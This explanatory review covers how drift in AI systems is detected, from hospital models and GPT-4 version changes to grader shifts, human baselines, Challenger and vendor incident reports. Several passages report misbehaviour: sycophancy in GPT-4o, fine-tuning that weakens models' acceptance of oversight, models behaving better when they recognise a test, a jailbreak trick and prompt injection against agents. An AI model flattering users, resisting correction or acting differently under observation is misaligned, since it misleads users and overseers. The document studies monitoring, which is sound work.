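About two-thirds of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, according to a national survey analysed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The best figures on monitoring come from the survey's 2024 round. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.1% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated or monitored them after introducing them. This figure appears to count only hospitals that did so for all or most of their models, so the share that did any monitoring is probably higher. However, hospitals reported their own practices, and a single check after launch may count as monitoring.

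The survey results do not show what reference the hospitals used. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other specialists. Most described informal checks, and nearly all the failures they recalled were found by chance or through an improvised check. One worked at a medical institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. That system may not have been a learned one, but the case shows how long hospital staff can work with wrong data. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so their accounts can't show how common each practice is.

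One physician said that the current method was to put a tool into use and check later whether it still matched its originally published performance. This gives a fixed baseline, though not necessarily the right one. Van Calster and colleagues report that models for diagnosing ovarian cancer had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 in specialist cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. A hospital whose results fall below the published figure may therefore have started below it, and it needs its own results from launch to tell whether performance has declined. Another specialist's team sets limits for drift and, when a measure crosses them, tries retraining the model or changing the thresholds. If the limits themselves change each time, they no longer provide a fixed baseline.

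Some hospitals may not know whom to ask for the original results. In the survey that Huang and colleagues analysed, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Records can also be lost, as in the FAMOS study, where the X-ray monitoring service kept its raw data for only 30 days and the researchers arrived too late at one site to reanalyse the inputs and outputs.

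## Repeated tests of language models across versions

A company that rents a language model can keep asking the same questions while the supplier changes the model, whereas the hospital models stayed the same while patients and care changed. A tester can look for changes in a language model by asking each version the same set of questions, but must allow for random variation and score every version's answers in the same way.

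### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The dispute about the best-known early test still matters to anyone designing a new one. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

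The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's answers shrank from an average of 638 characters in March to four in June, when the model called almost every number composite. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the loss came from the June version no longer reasoning before it answered.

The first version of the paper had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, and many readers took it as proof that the model had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this confuses capability with behaviour. A model gains its capabilities during months of expensive initial training, which developers do not repeat. Cheaper later training, called *fine-tuning*, affects which of those capabilities the model shows in response to a prompt. When they tested both versions on 500 composite numbers,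 the March version labelled almost all of them prime and the June version labelled almost all composite. They concluded that neither version could test whether a number is prime, and that only the usual guess had changed.

The mixed test in the revised paper weakens this objection, because a model that always gives the same answer cannot score 84% on it. But Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites that are products of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a prime factor below 30. The March version may have been able to recognise composites with small prime factors but not those without them.

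The programming results partly support both sides. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around the code even though the prompt asked for code only. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share was 70% for the June version, up from 52% for the earlier one. A company that fed the answers directly into another program would have seen its product break, while someone who copied the code by hand might have noticed an improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. A tester can distinguish the two by scoring each answer both as received and with any extra text removed.

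Average scores also understate how much changes. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes and made new ones. One common trick got the June version to answer 31% of dangerous questions, down from 78% in March.

### How much identical runs differ

Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to an opinion survey changed. Chen and colleagues ran a small test to see how much of this change was random. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, so random variation explains only a small part of the change.

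This variation has two sources. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities themselves fluctuate even at zero temperature. The supplier processes each request together with other customers' requests and may send the next request to a different machine, and both can slightly alter the calculation.

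Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated the same prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, equivalent to about seven in 30 runs, and 9% for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

These figures compare only the wording, so two answers with the same meaning count as different. A null test is useful only if it uses the same score as the main test. If that score is the share of correct answers, it may barely change even when the wording varies in every run.

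### Successive generations of open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations each of four lines of small models that anyone can download (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, bias and safety. Comparing each generation with the next on each test gave 40 comparisons. The average change, whether up or down, was 8.0 percentage points, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines.

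To estimate how much of this was chance, Fan and colleagues simulated scores for models that did not change between generations and found an average change of 2.2 points. They treat this as a rough estimate because the simulation ignores that every model answered the same questions. Four of the five tests also differ from their standard versions, and three of the eight steps changed the size of the model. The results are still good evidence that a buyer should not assume a new generation will match the old one's scores.

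They are weaker evidence of slow decline, because a slow decline would show consecutive losses. The scores form 20 series of three generations, and four of them fall twice in a row. About three would do so if the scores came in random order. The largest of the four declines was in Gemma's truthfulness score, which fell from 44.8% to 35.2% and then to 29.7%. A buyer who compared only the last two generations would have seen a loss of 5.5 points instead of 15.1.

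### One name, different behaviour

A new generation of a model has a new name, so customers know when to test again. But suppliers can also change the model behind an existing name. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes weaken the connection between published evaluations and the model people use.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns. A grader looked for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. Both projects tested a model named gpt-5-chat-latest through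 the API, OpenAI's interface for other programs. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and about the reverse in October.

ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a difference between the two set-ups is a less likely explanation. A model name that ends in "latest" can refer to different versions over time. In this case the change was a large improvement, but anyone still relying on the August result in October would have been badly wrong. Testing through the API can also be misleading about the product that most people use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ordinary chat window.

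Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a change in behaviour even under a model name that includes a date, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A program tried 11 styles of answering, GPT-4o judged the answers, and the program then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how strongly the preferences learned on one type of task affected the program's choices on another. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 (Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong), but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

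Liu reached the model through an intermediary, which could also explain the result if it altered the requests or passed them to a different model. On 27 June, tests through a different service again found a strong effect, so if an update caused the result, it must have been reversed within weeks or affected only one route. The paper is inconsistent about whether Liu repeated the test through OpenAI's own interface.

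The exact zeros are also suspicious. The program picks styles at random, so runs should differ slightly even if the judge has no preferences. One ordinary explanation is that the judge's verdicts were no longer reaching the program. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excludes zeros from another GPT-4o test as a data artefact. Testing a second model through the same intermediary could have helped settle the question, as testing ChatGPT-4o did for Kirgis and colleagues.

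Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect when a model changes but its name stays the same. They send the model a single letter, "x", and record the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. After several repeats, they compare the average probabilities with those from an earlier period. To allow for noise, they mix the two sets of samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a difference as large as the one they observed.

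In trials on five small models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 and $332 for two methods that compare the models' answers. But the method shows only that something changed, not whether the change matters to users. It also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services on one large marketplace returned.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 changes. Of these, 34 were in models whose weights are public. A company that runs such a model can still compress it to save money, switch to different software or hardware, or add hidden instructions.

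### Steps and slow drift

Most of these results show abrupt changes. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated its tests of ChatGPT over several months and found noticeable changes from March to April and from June to July 2023, with little change in between. For example, a reading-comprehension score fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. The studies by Chen and Kirgis used only two test dates, so they cannot distinguish one large update from several small ones. The hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues could easily miss slow drift because they compared new samples with a running reference of 100 samples, out of roughly 9,000 for each service.

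None of these studies shows a single version slowly getting worse, and there is little reason to expect that, because a supplier normally keeps a model's weights fixed until it replaces them. Any slow change would be across successive versions. The clearest such sequence of versions comes from models that people use as graders.

### When the grader changes

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked 20 language models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. Five of the models were successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released between February and September 2026. The table shows their verdicts on the same sample of 22 to 24 papers.

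| Reviewer | Votes to accept |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share accepted fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. The newer version rejected 95 papers that the older one had accepted and accepted none that the older one had rejected. Rerunning either version on the smaller sample changed the verdict on only one paper, so noise cannot explain the drop.

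Suppose a company had used these models to grade a program that writes research papers, always switching to the newest version. The program's scores would have collapsed within a year even if the program had stayed the same. The grader is part of the reference, so replacing the grader changes the reference even when the questions and the passing score stay fixed.

Telling the grader how strict to be did not solve the problem. When Guo's prompt stated that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A fixed correction would not work either, because the gap between the two versions ranged from 14 to 68 points depending on the set of papers. The versions agreed more on rankings than on verdicts, and their rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73. This was lower than the correlation between two runs of the same version, which was 0.87 for Opus 5.5 and 0.94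 for Opus 4.6, so the rankings had also changed somewhat between versions.

The newer version's written reviews were more critical, so a stricter cut-off alone does not explain the change. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate the other's text. Using the newer version's reviews instead of the older one's lowered the acceptance share by 35 points. The drop was still 24 points after another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language. The rewritten reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, and a third model judged that the papers' text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses from each. The newer version may well be a more thorough grader, but even an improvement in grading means that new scores can't be directly compared with old ones.

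*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new grader on a fixed set of examples before using it. If the scores have only shifted up or down, the owner can recalibrate them. If the order of the examples has changed, the owner should rescore the old answers with the new grader. If the new grader can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, the owner should not use it. The owner cannot always keep using the old grader instead. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months. If a grader's weights are public, the owner can keep a copy.

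### A test with known precision

Most reports of drift in language models give the change in a score but not the smallest change the test could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) set out to measure that limit for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Only Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers.

Kaplan tested three traits, each with its own set of questions. The *self-interest* set tests whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require, the *oversight* set tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and the third tests whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, in six different wordings, and the third has 35. Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not. It makes mistakes, but if it makes the same ones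 before and after a change, they largely cancel out in the comparison.

Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every version of the models answered all the questions twice, and compared the two sets of answers. For self-interest, the difference was typically about 3 points in either direction and averaged 0.6 over 40 versions. It was statistically significant in two of the 40, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

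Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning each model on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Some versions used only correct answers, and in others subtly harmful answers replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct ones. The version trained only on correct answers was the reference, because fine-tuning can change a model even if the data are harmless. For example, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone.

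Each comparison pairs the two versions' answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The analysis also treats the six wordings of a question as a single unit. A model that answers one wording incorrectly will often answer the others incorrectly too, so counting 180 answers as independent would overstate the result's precision.

From the remaining noise, Kaplan calculated the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points. Detecting drifts half as large would take four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly help, because the grader caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

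These limits cast doubt on many published results. Studies often report that a model misbehaves in less than 1% of answers. To distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

When Kaplan found no drift, Kaplan also reported a bound on how much the test could have missed. For example, Qwen's self-interest score after training on 75% harmful data was within 3 points of the reference, as long as the model reasoned first. Each bound applies only to the two versions compared, so losses could still add up over successive updates, as can happen with non-inferiority margins. Kaplan avoided this by comparing the models trained on each dose of harmful data with the same reference.

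### Changes that an overall score hides

In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Qwen's overall score fell by 2.6 points after training on harmful data alone, which was within the noise. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. An operator who tracked only the overall score would have concluded that nothing had changed.

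With so many traits, some will show a large drop by chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two and repeated the test. This time the drop in self-interest was 12 points, still well above the noise, but the result for oversight was unclear.

The same problem affects live monitoring. Li simulated a decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics did not detect it at any of three sampling rates, but separate monitors for each topic did. Similarly, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) reports that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal declines between versions that overall scores miss. But running more tests requires a stricter threshold for each one.

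### Changes that reasoning hides

Kaplan's most surprising result concerns Qwen's reasoning. The table shows how far its self-interest score moved from the reference. The last column, the internal reading, shows how far the model's internal activity moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share of training data | Score change, reasoning on | Score change, reasoning off | Internal reading |
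|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful training data rose, and the internal readings shifted along with them. The same weights gave almost unchanged answers with reasoning on until 90% of the data was harmful. The medical answers followed a similar pattern. After training on 75% harmful data, Qwen gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

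A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, self-interest fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The model did not appear to be planning something harmful and then concealing it, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of cases.

Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect. Reasoning also brings every version close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but this limited room cannot account for most of a 30-point drop.

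A steady change inside a model can appear as a sudden change in its answers. Suppose the share of harmful material in a company's training data grew a little with each update. Scores on a test with reasoning turned on would barely change for a long time, then drop suddenly. The company might blame the latest update, although the problem had been building up since the first. Comparing each version with the launch version would not reveal the problem much earlier, because the scores would hardly respond to it before the drop.

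Kaplan did not observe such a sequence, because each dose was a separate fine-tune rather than a successive stage of one model. The results at 90%, 95% and 99% come from one training run each. With reasoning on, the comparisons also ran on different servers, which could shift a score by up to 3 points. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

Internal readings also have limits. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice changed its power-seeking reading about twice as much as replacing the correct advice with harmful advice did, but it did not worsen the model's answers on self-interest. Testers therefore need to compare a reading with one from a model that had similar but harmless training. They also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. Where the supplier allows it, customers can instead run the same test with reasoning switched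 off, which in this experiment revealed much of the same change. This is especially important for companies that shorten or disable reasoning to save money, because their users get the answers that a standard test would miss.

### When models know the questions

A fixed set of questions makes versions comparable, but a model may recognise it as a test and behave better than it would with real users. Two language models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Among the questions on self-interest, those that looked most like a test showed no less drift than the rest, so recognition probably didn't distort that result. But the experiment did not include a model that deliberately hides its behaviour, and a good score from such a model would prove little.

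A model may also have seen the questions or answers in its training data. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers on which ICLR had already decided. It recognised 28, and all 27 first authors it named were correct. Opus 4.6 voted to accept all 11 of the decided papers it claimed to recognise, compared with about five expected from its verdicts on similar papers. It also claimed to recognise new papers that first appeared months after its release, so some of its claims must have been false. Even false claims of recognition may therefore go with better grades.

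Models can also become more familiar with a test from version to version as more discussion of it appears online, and this can hide a slow decline. Suppose a model can answer 80% of unfamiliar questions at launch, and its successor can answer only 75%. If the successor has memorised the answers to a fifth of the old test, it will get that fifth right and 75% of the rest, so it will also score 80%, and the test will show no decline.

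Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using the newest programming problems available. They then published all their prompts and the models' answers, which lets other researchers check the work but also makes the questions available as training data. Guo used papers still under review, so no model could have been trained on the decisions.

New questions again make it hard to compare scores across versions. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the new papers in Guo's main sample, but only 28% of the older ones that it did not claim to recognise. Guo selected the two samples differently, so the gap is weak evidence about the papers' quality, but it shows that changing the material can change a score more than most updates do. A tester can limit this effect by replacing only a few questions at a time and, as with any new anchor, running the old version of the model on the new questions too.

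## How people and organisations come to accept worse performance

A company can keep its test questions and its AI grader fixed, but people still label examples, check samples of answers and decide which alarms deserve attention. They judge against their own idea of a bad answer, which can change without anyone noticing.

### Judging faults that become rarer or more common

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout, while for another, that share fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people in that second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

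The shift still occurred when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered money for consistent answers. The researchers found the same pattern when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. As clear cases became rare, people put milder ones in the same category.

The reverse experiment, in which blue dots became more common, matters more for detecting decline. People called fewer of the borderline dots blue. Suppose reviewers reject 10 of every 100 answers from a model at launch, and the answers then get worse until 16 of every 100 would fail by the launch standard. If the reviewers now pass 6 of those 16, they still reject 10, and their records show no decline.

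Judging research proposals is the closest of these tasks to reviewing AI output, because participants read a text and applied a vague standard. But the participants were not professional reviewers, who often have written guidelines and worked examples, and each session was short. The experiments are therefore a reason to check reviewers for this shift, but not a basis for estimating its size.

Other research has found the opposite effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* explains that people who search images for a rare target usually miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. They become more reluctant to report a target and give up searching sooner. In breast cancer screening, for example, cancer may be present in only 0.5% of images. An engineer who checks code from an AI agent that is nearly always right may face the same problem.

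*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes the two effects as opposite biases, and which one occurs can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. People who get this feedback tend to miss rare targets, while people who don't tend to widen the category, as Levari's participants did. Many people who grade AI answers never learn whether a grade was right, so Levari's result may describe them better than it describes a programmer who soon finds out whether the code works.

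An employer can measure either shift by mixing old answers into the reviewers' normal work and comparing the new verdicts with those from launch. Borderline answers are the most useful, since reviewers will probably keep rejecting terrible ones even if their standard has moved. Li used fixed answers in the same way to monitor an AI judge. Human reviewers may recognise repeated answers, so the employer needs a large stock and should show each one rarely.

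### How quickly people forget what was normal

Levari's participants adjusted within one session. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) describes a slower adjustment. The researchers used more than 2 billion US Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 to measure how often people in each county posted about the weather. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts, but the effect faded if the county had experienced similar temperatures in recent years. The researchers estimated that people's sense of normal weather came mainly from the weather two to eight years earlier.

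If each of those years counts equally, the reference is on average five years old. With steady warming of 0.04°C a year, the weather would seem only 0.2°C warmer than normal, however long the warming had lasted. After 80 years, the real change would be 3.2°C. A running average in a monitor lags in the same way.

Moore and colleagues found that posts about unusual temperatures became rarer but no less negative. They concluded that people had stopped finding the temperatures remarkable but still minded them as much. A company that counts complaints about its chatbot runs a similar risk, because complaints may fall when users stop expecting better. Asking users directly how well the chatbot works might still reveal their dissatisfaction.

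The two-to-eight-year figure for weather does not apply to AI. Weather has a yearly cycle and people experience it every day, while suppliers may replace a chatbot several times a year and many users have only used one for a short time. Dissatisfied customers can also leave, unlike people living with the weather, and their complaints then drop out of later counts. Measuring the equivalent period for AI would require following the same users for years while the product's quality changed by known amounts.

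Some events still stand out even as people's sense of normal shifts. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analysed 1,605 survey responses comparing the weather in 2022 with earlier years. After controlling for other features of the weather, each additional record-breaking day raised the rating of daytime heat by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale. The effect is small, at less than 0.2 points for 20 such days. But a record is a comparison with all earlier measurements, so announcing one reminds people of an older standard they may have forgotten.

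### Showing a gradual change as yes or no

The way an organisation displays its records can also make slow change easier to see. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told participants about a fictional town that had slowly become warmer. Some saw a graph of its winter temperatures over several decades, and others saw a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change roughly one point higher on a ten-point scale, and the researchers found a similar difference with data from real lakes.

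Their explanation is that a yes-or-no record creates an impression of sudden change. A lake that froze in most winters early in the record but in few later ones seems to have passed a turning point, even if the temperature rose steadily. A steady rise on a temperature graph is easier to dismiss because each year differs only slightly from those around it.

A company could mark each week in which its model's error rate exceeded a fixed limit. Managers might notice that such weeks had gone from rare to usual, even if they would have ignored a gently rising line on a graph. The limit must stay fixed, because one based on last year's average would rise with the errors and keep the share of bad weeks low.

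If measurements follow a normal distribution, displaying only whether each is above or below the middle discards about 36% of the information about a small shift in the average. A drift detector should therefore use the original numbers, even if people see the simpler version. The simpler version can also appear to show a turning point, which can mislead staff into blaming whichever update came just before it.

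The experiments support only part of this use. Participants saw the whole history at once, so they did not have to notice the change while living through it, and nobody's job depended on the answer. The result is therefore evidence about how to present old records to managers, which is useful only if someone has kept those records.

### Forgotten fish stocks

In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and measures further losses from there. He called this *shifting baseline syndrome* and suggested using old anecdotes to learn what stocks used to be like, such as one about a fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets.

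In this case the baseline moves because people are replaced, even if no individual forgets anything. Staff turnover could have the same effect in a company that runs a learned system, and much faster than generational change. Pauly's short essay presents an argument and does not measure how scientists' baselines changed. Anecdotes are also a poor substitute for measurements, since people tend to remember and retell unusual catches.

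### The Challenger launch decision

Organisations can also absorb a decline while keeping thorough records. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied how the US space agency NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of a booster, and the design did not allow hot gas to damage them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a sequence that repeated itself for years:

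1. A test or flight produced a signal of potential danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

The first sign of a problem came in 1977, when a test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly instead of closing it. Engineers made changes and judged the joint acceptable. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, they found that gas had eroded an O-ring by about 1.3 mm. Laboratory tests suggested that a ring could still seal with nearly twice that damage, so the reviewers decided there was a safety margin. In 1985, gas got past the first ring in some joints, and the reviewers relied on the second ring to seal them.

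The reviewers then took each successful flight with a damaged ring as support for accepting damage on the next. They compared new damage with what they had accepted before, not with the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers made each exception part of the standard by following the official procedures.

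On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's last launch, the forecast was for unusually cold weather. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting until the O-rings that sealed the booster joints would be at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. A booster joint failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

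The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Anyone who had made this comparison before the launch would have seen a strong warning. In deciding to launch, NASA accepted slightly more damage than before, but it also moved abruptly to conditions far outside its experience.

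Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, gave a different explanation from Vaughan's. He blamed managers who put their customer's wishes ahead of the engineers' judgement. Six months before the launch, he had warned in a memo that a failure could kill the crew, so the danger had not come to seem normal to everyone. Vaughan accepts that there was pressure to launch, but argues that it worked mainly through the organisation's culture and routines rather than through managers who knowingly risked lives. Both explanations can fit the same events, since years of accepting damage made it easier for managers to overrule a late objection.

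Challenger became a case study because it ended in disaster. Engineers often find that a part behaves differently from its design, investigate it and correctly conclude that it is safe. A single failure cannot show how often such decisions go wrong, and it is easy to call a decision normalisation once the outcome is known. Before an accident, it is more useful to ask what evidence supports the relaxed standard. A laboratory test of an eroded O-ring is real evidence, though only for the conditions tested, and it is much stronger than a run of flights that happened to survive.

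### Trust in AI agents

The same distinction matters for AI agents that can read messages, run programs or spend money. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommends security researcher Johann Rehberger's essay of the same title, which applies Vaughan's idea to these agents. Rehberger is concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them. Rehberger argues that companies mistake the absence of a serious attack for evidence of safety, then give agents more freedom with less human checking.

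The statistical part of this argument is sound. If an agent has taken 1,000 independent actions without causing harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day could then expect up to 30 harmful ones a day. This limit also assumes that conditions stay the same. Attackers may wait until agents control more money, so a quiet period is weak evidence of what will happen when agents become worth attacking.

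The comparison with Challenger is looser. NASA's engineers could measure damage after each flight, and officials formally accepted it. A company that has seen no attack may have no damage to review, and its staff may never formally decide to check less. The essay relies on analogy and examples, and does not measure how far companies have relaxed their checks or how much harm resulted.

A company could partly measure how well its staff check actions by planting harmless errors among those they must approve. If the staff caught 80% of the errors in the first month and 40% a year later, their checking would have become less effective, whether or not an attack had occurred. The company would have to keep the errors equally hard to spot, because a change in difficulty could also change the share caught.

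### An update that pleased users too much

Developers' incident reports show how real declines in AI products escaped notice. The record is uneven because companies choose what to publish and undetected declines go unreported. The reports also rely on the companies' own investigations.

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

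The change was sudden. OpenAI started the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not reveal this combined effect, and a plan for updating a medical device can have the same gap.

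OpenAI's update did well on the usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

A fixed anchor would not have prevented this mistake if it had used the same measures. Users may prefer a flattering answer to a useful one, so comparing their ratings with those from launch could have made the update look even better. OpenAI added the missing tests for sycophancy, decided that behaviour problems could block a release, and promised to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It also planned an optional trial phase and committed to announcing even subtle updates.

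OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. OpenAI's account gives no sycophancy scores for the earlier versions, so sycophancy may have grown before April 2025, but the published evidence shows only the sudden increase.

### Sudden faults that looked like a general decline

The tests can also be too noisy to detect a fault, or be run in the wrong place. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The models themselves had not changed.

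The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made these errors much more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, they affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the incident.

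The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens, which occasionally returned completely wrong results. An earlier repair had hidden this fault since December 2024. The fault appeared when engineers removed the repair, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

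Users began complaining in early August, before Anthropic's tests detected the problem, but at first their complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. By late August there were enough complaints to prompt an investigation. The tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident notice, the company announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, 38 days after the first fault began.

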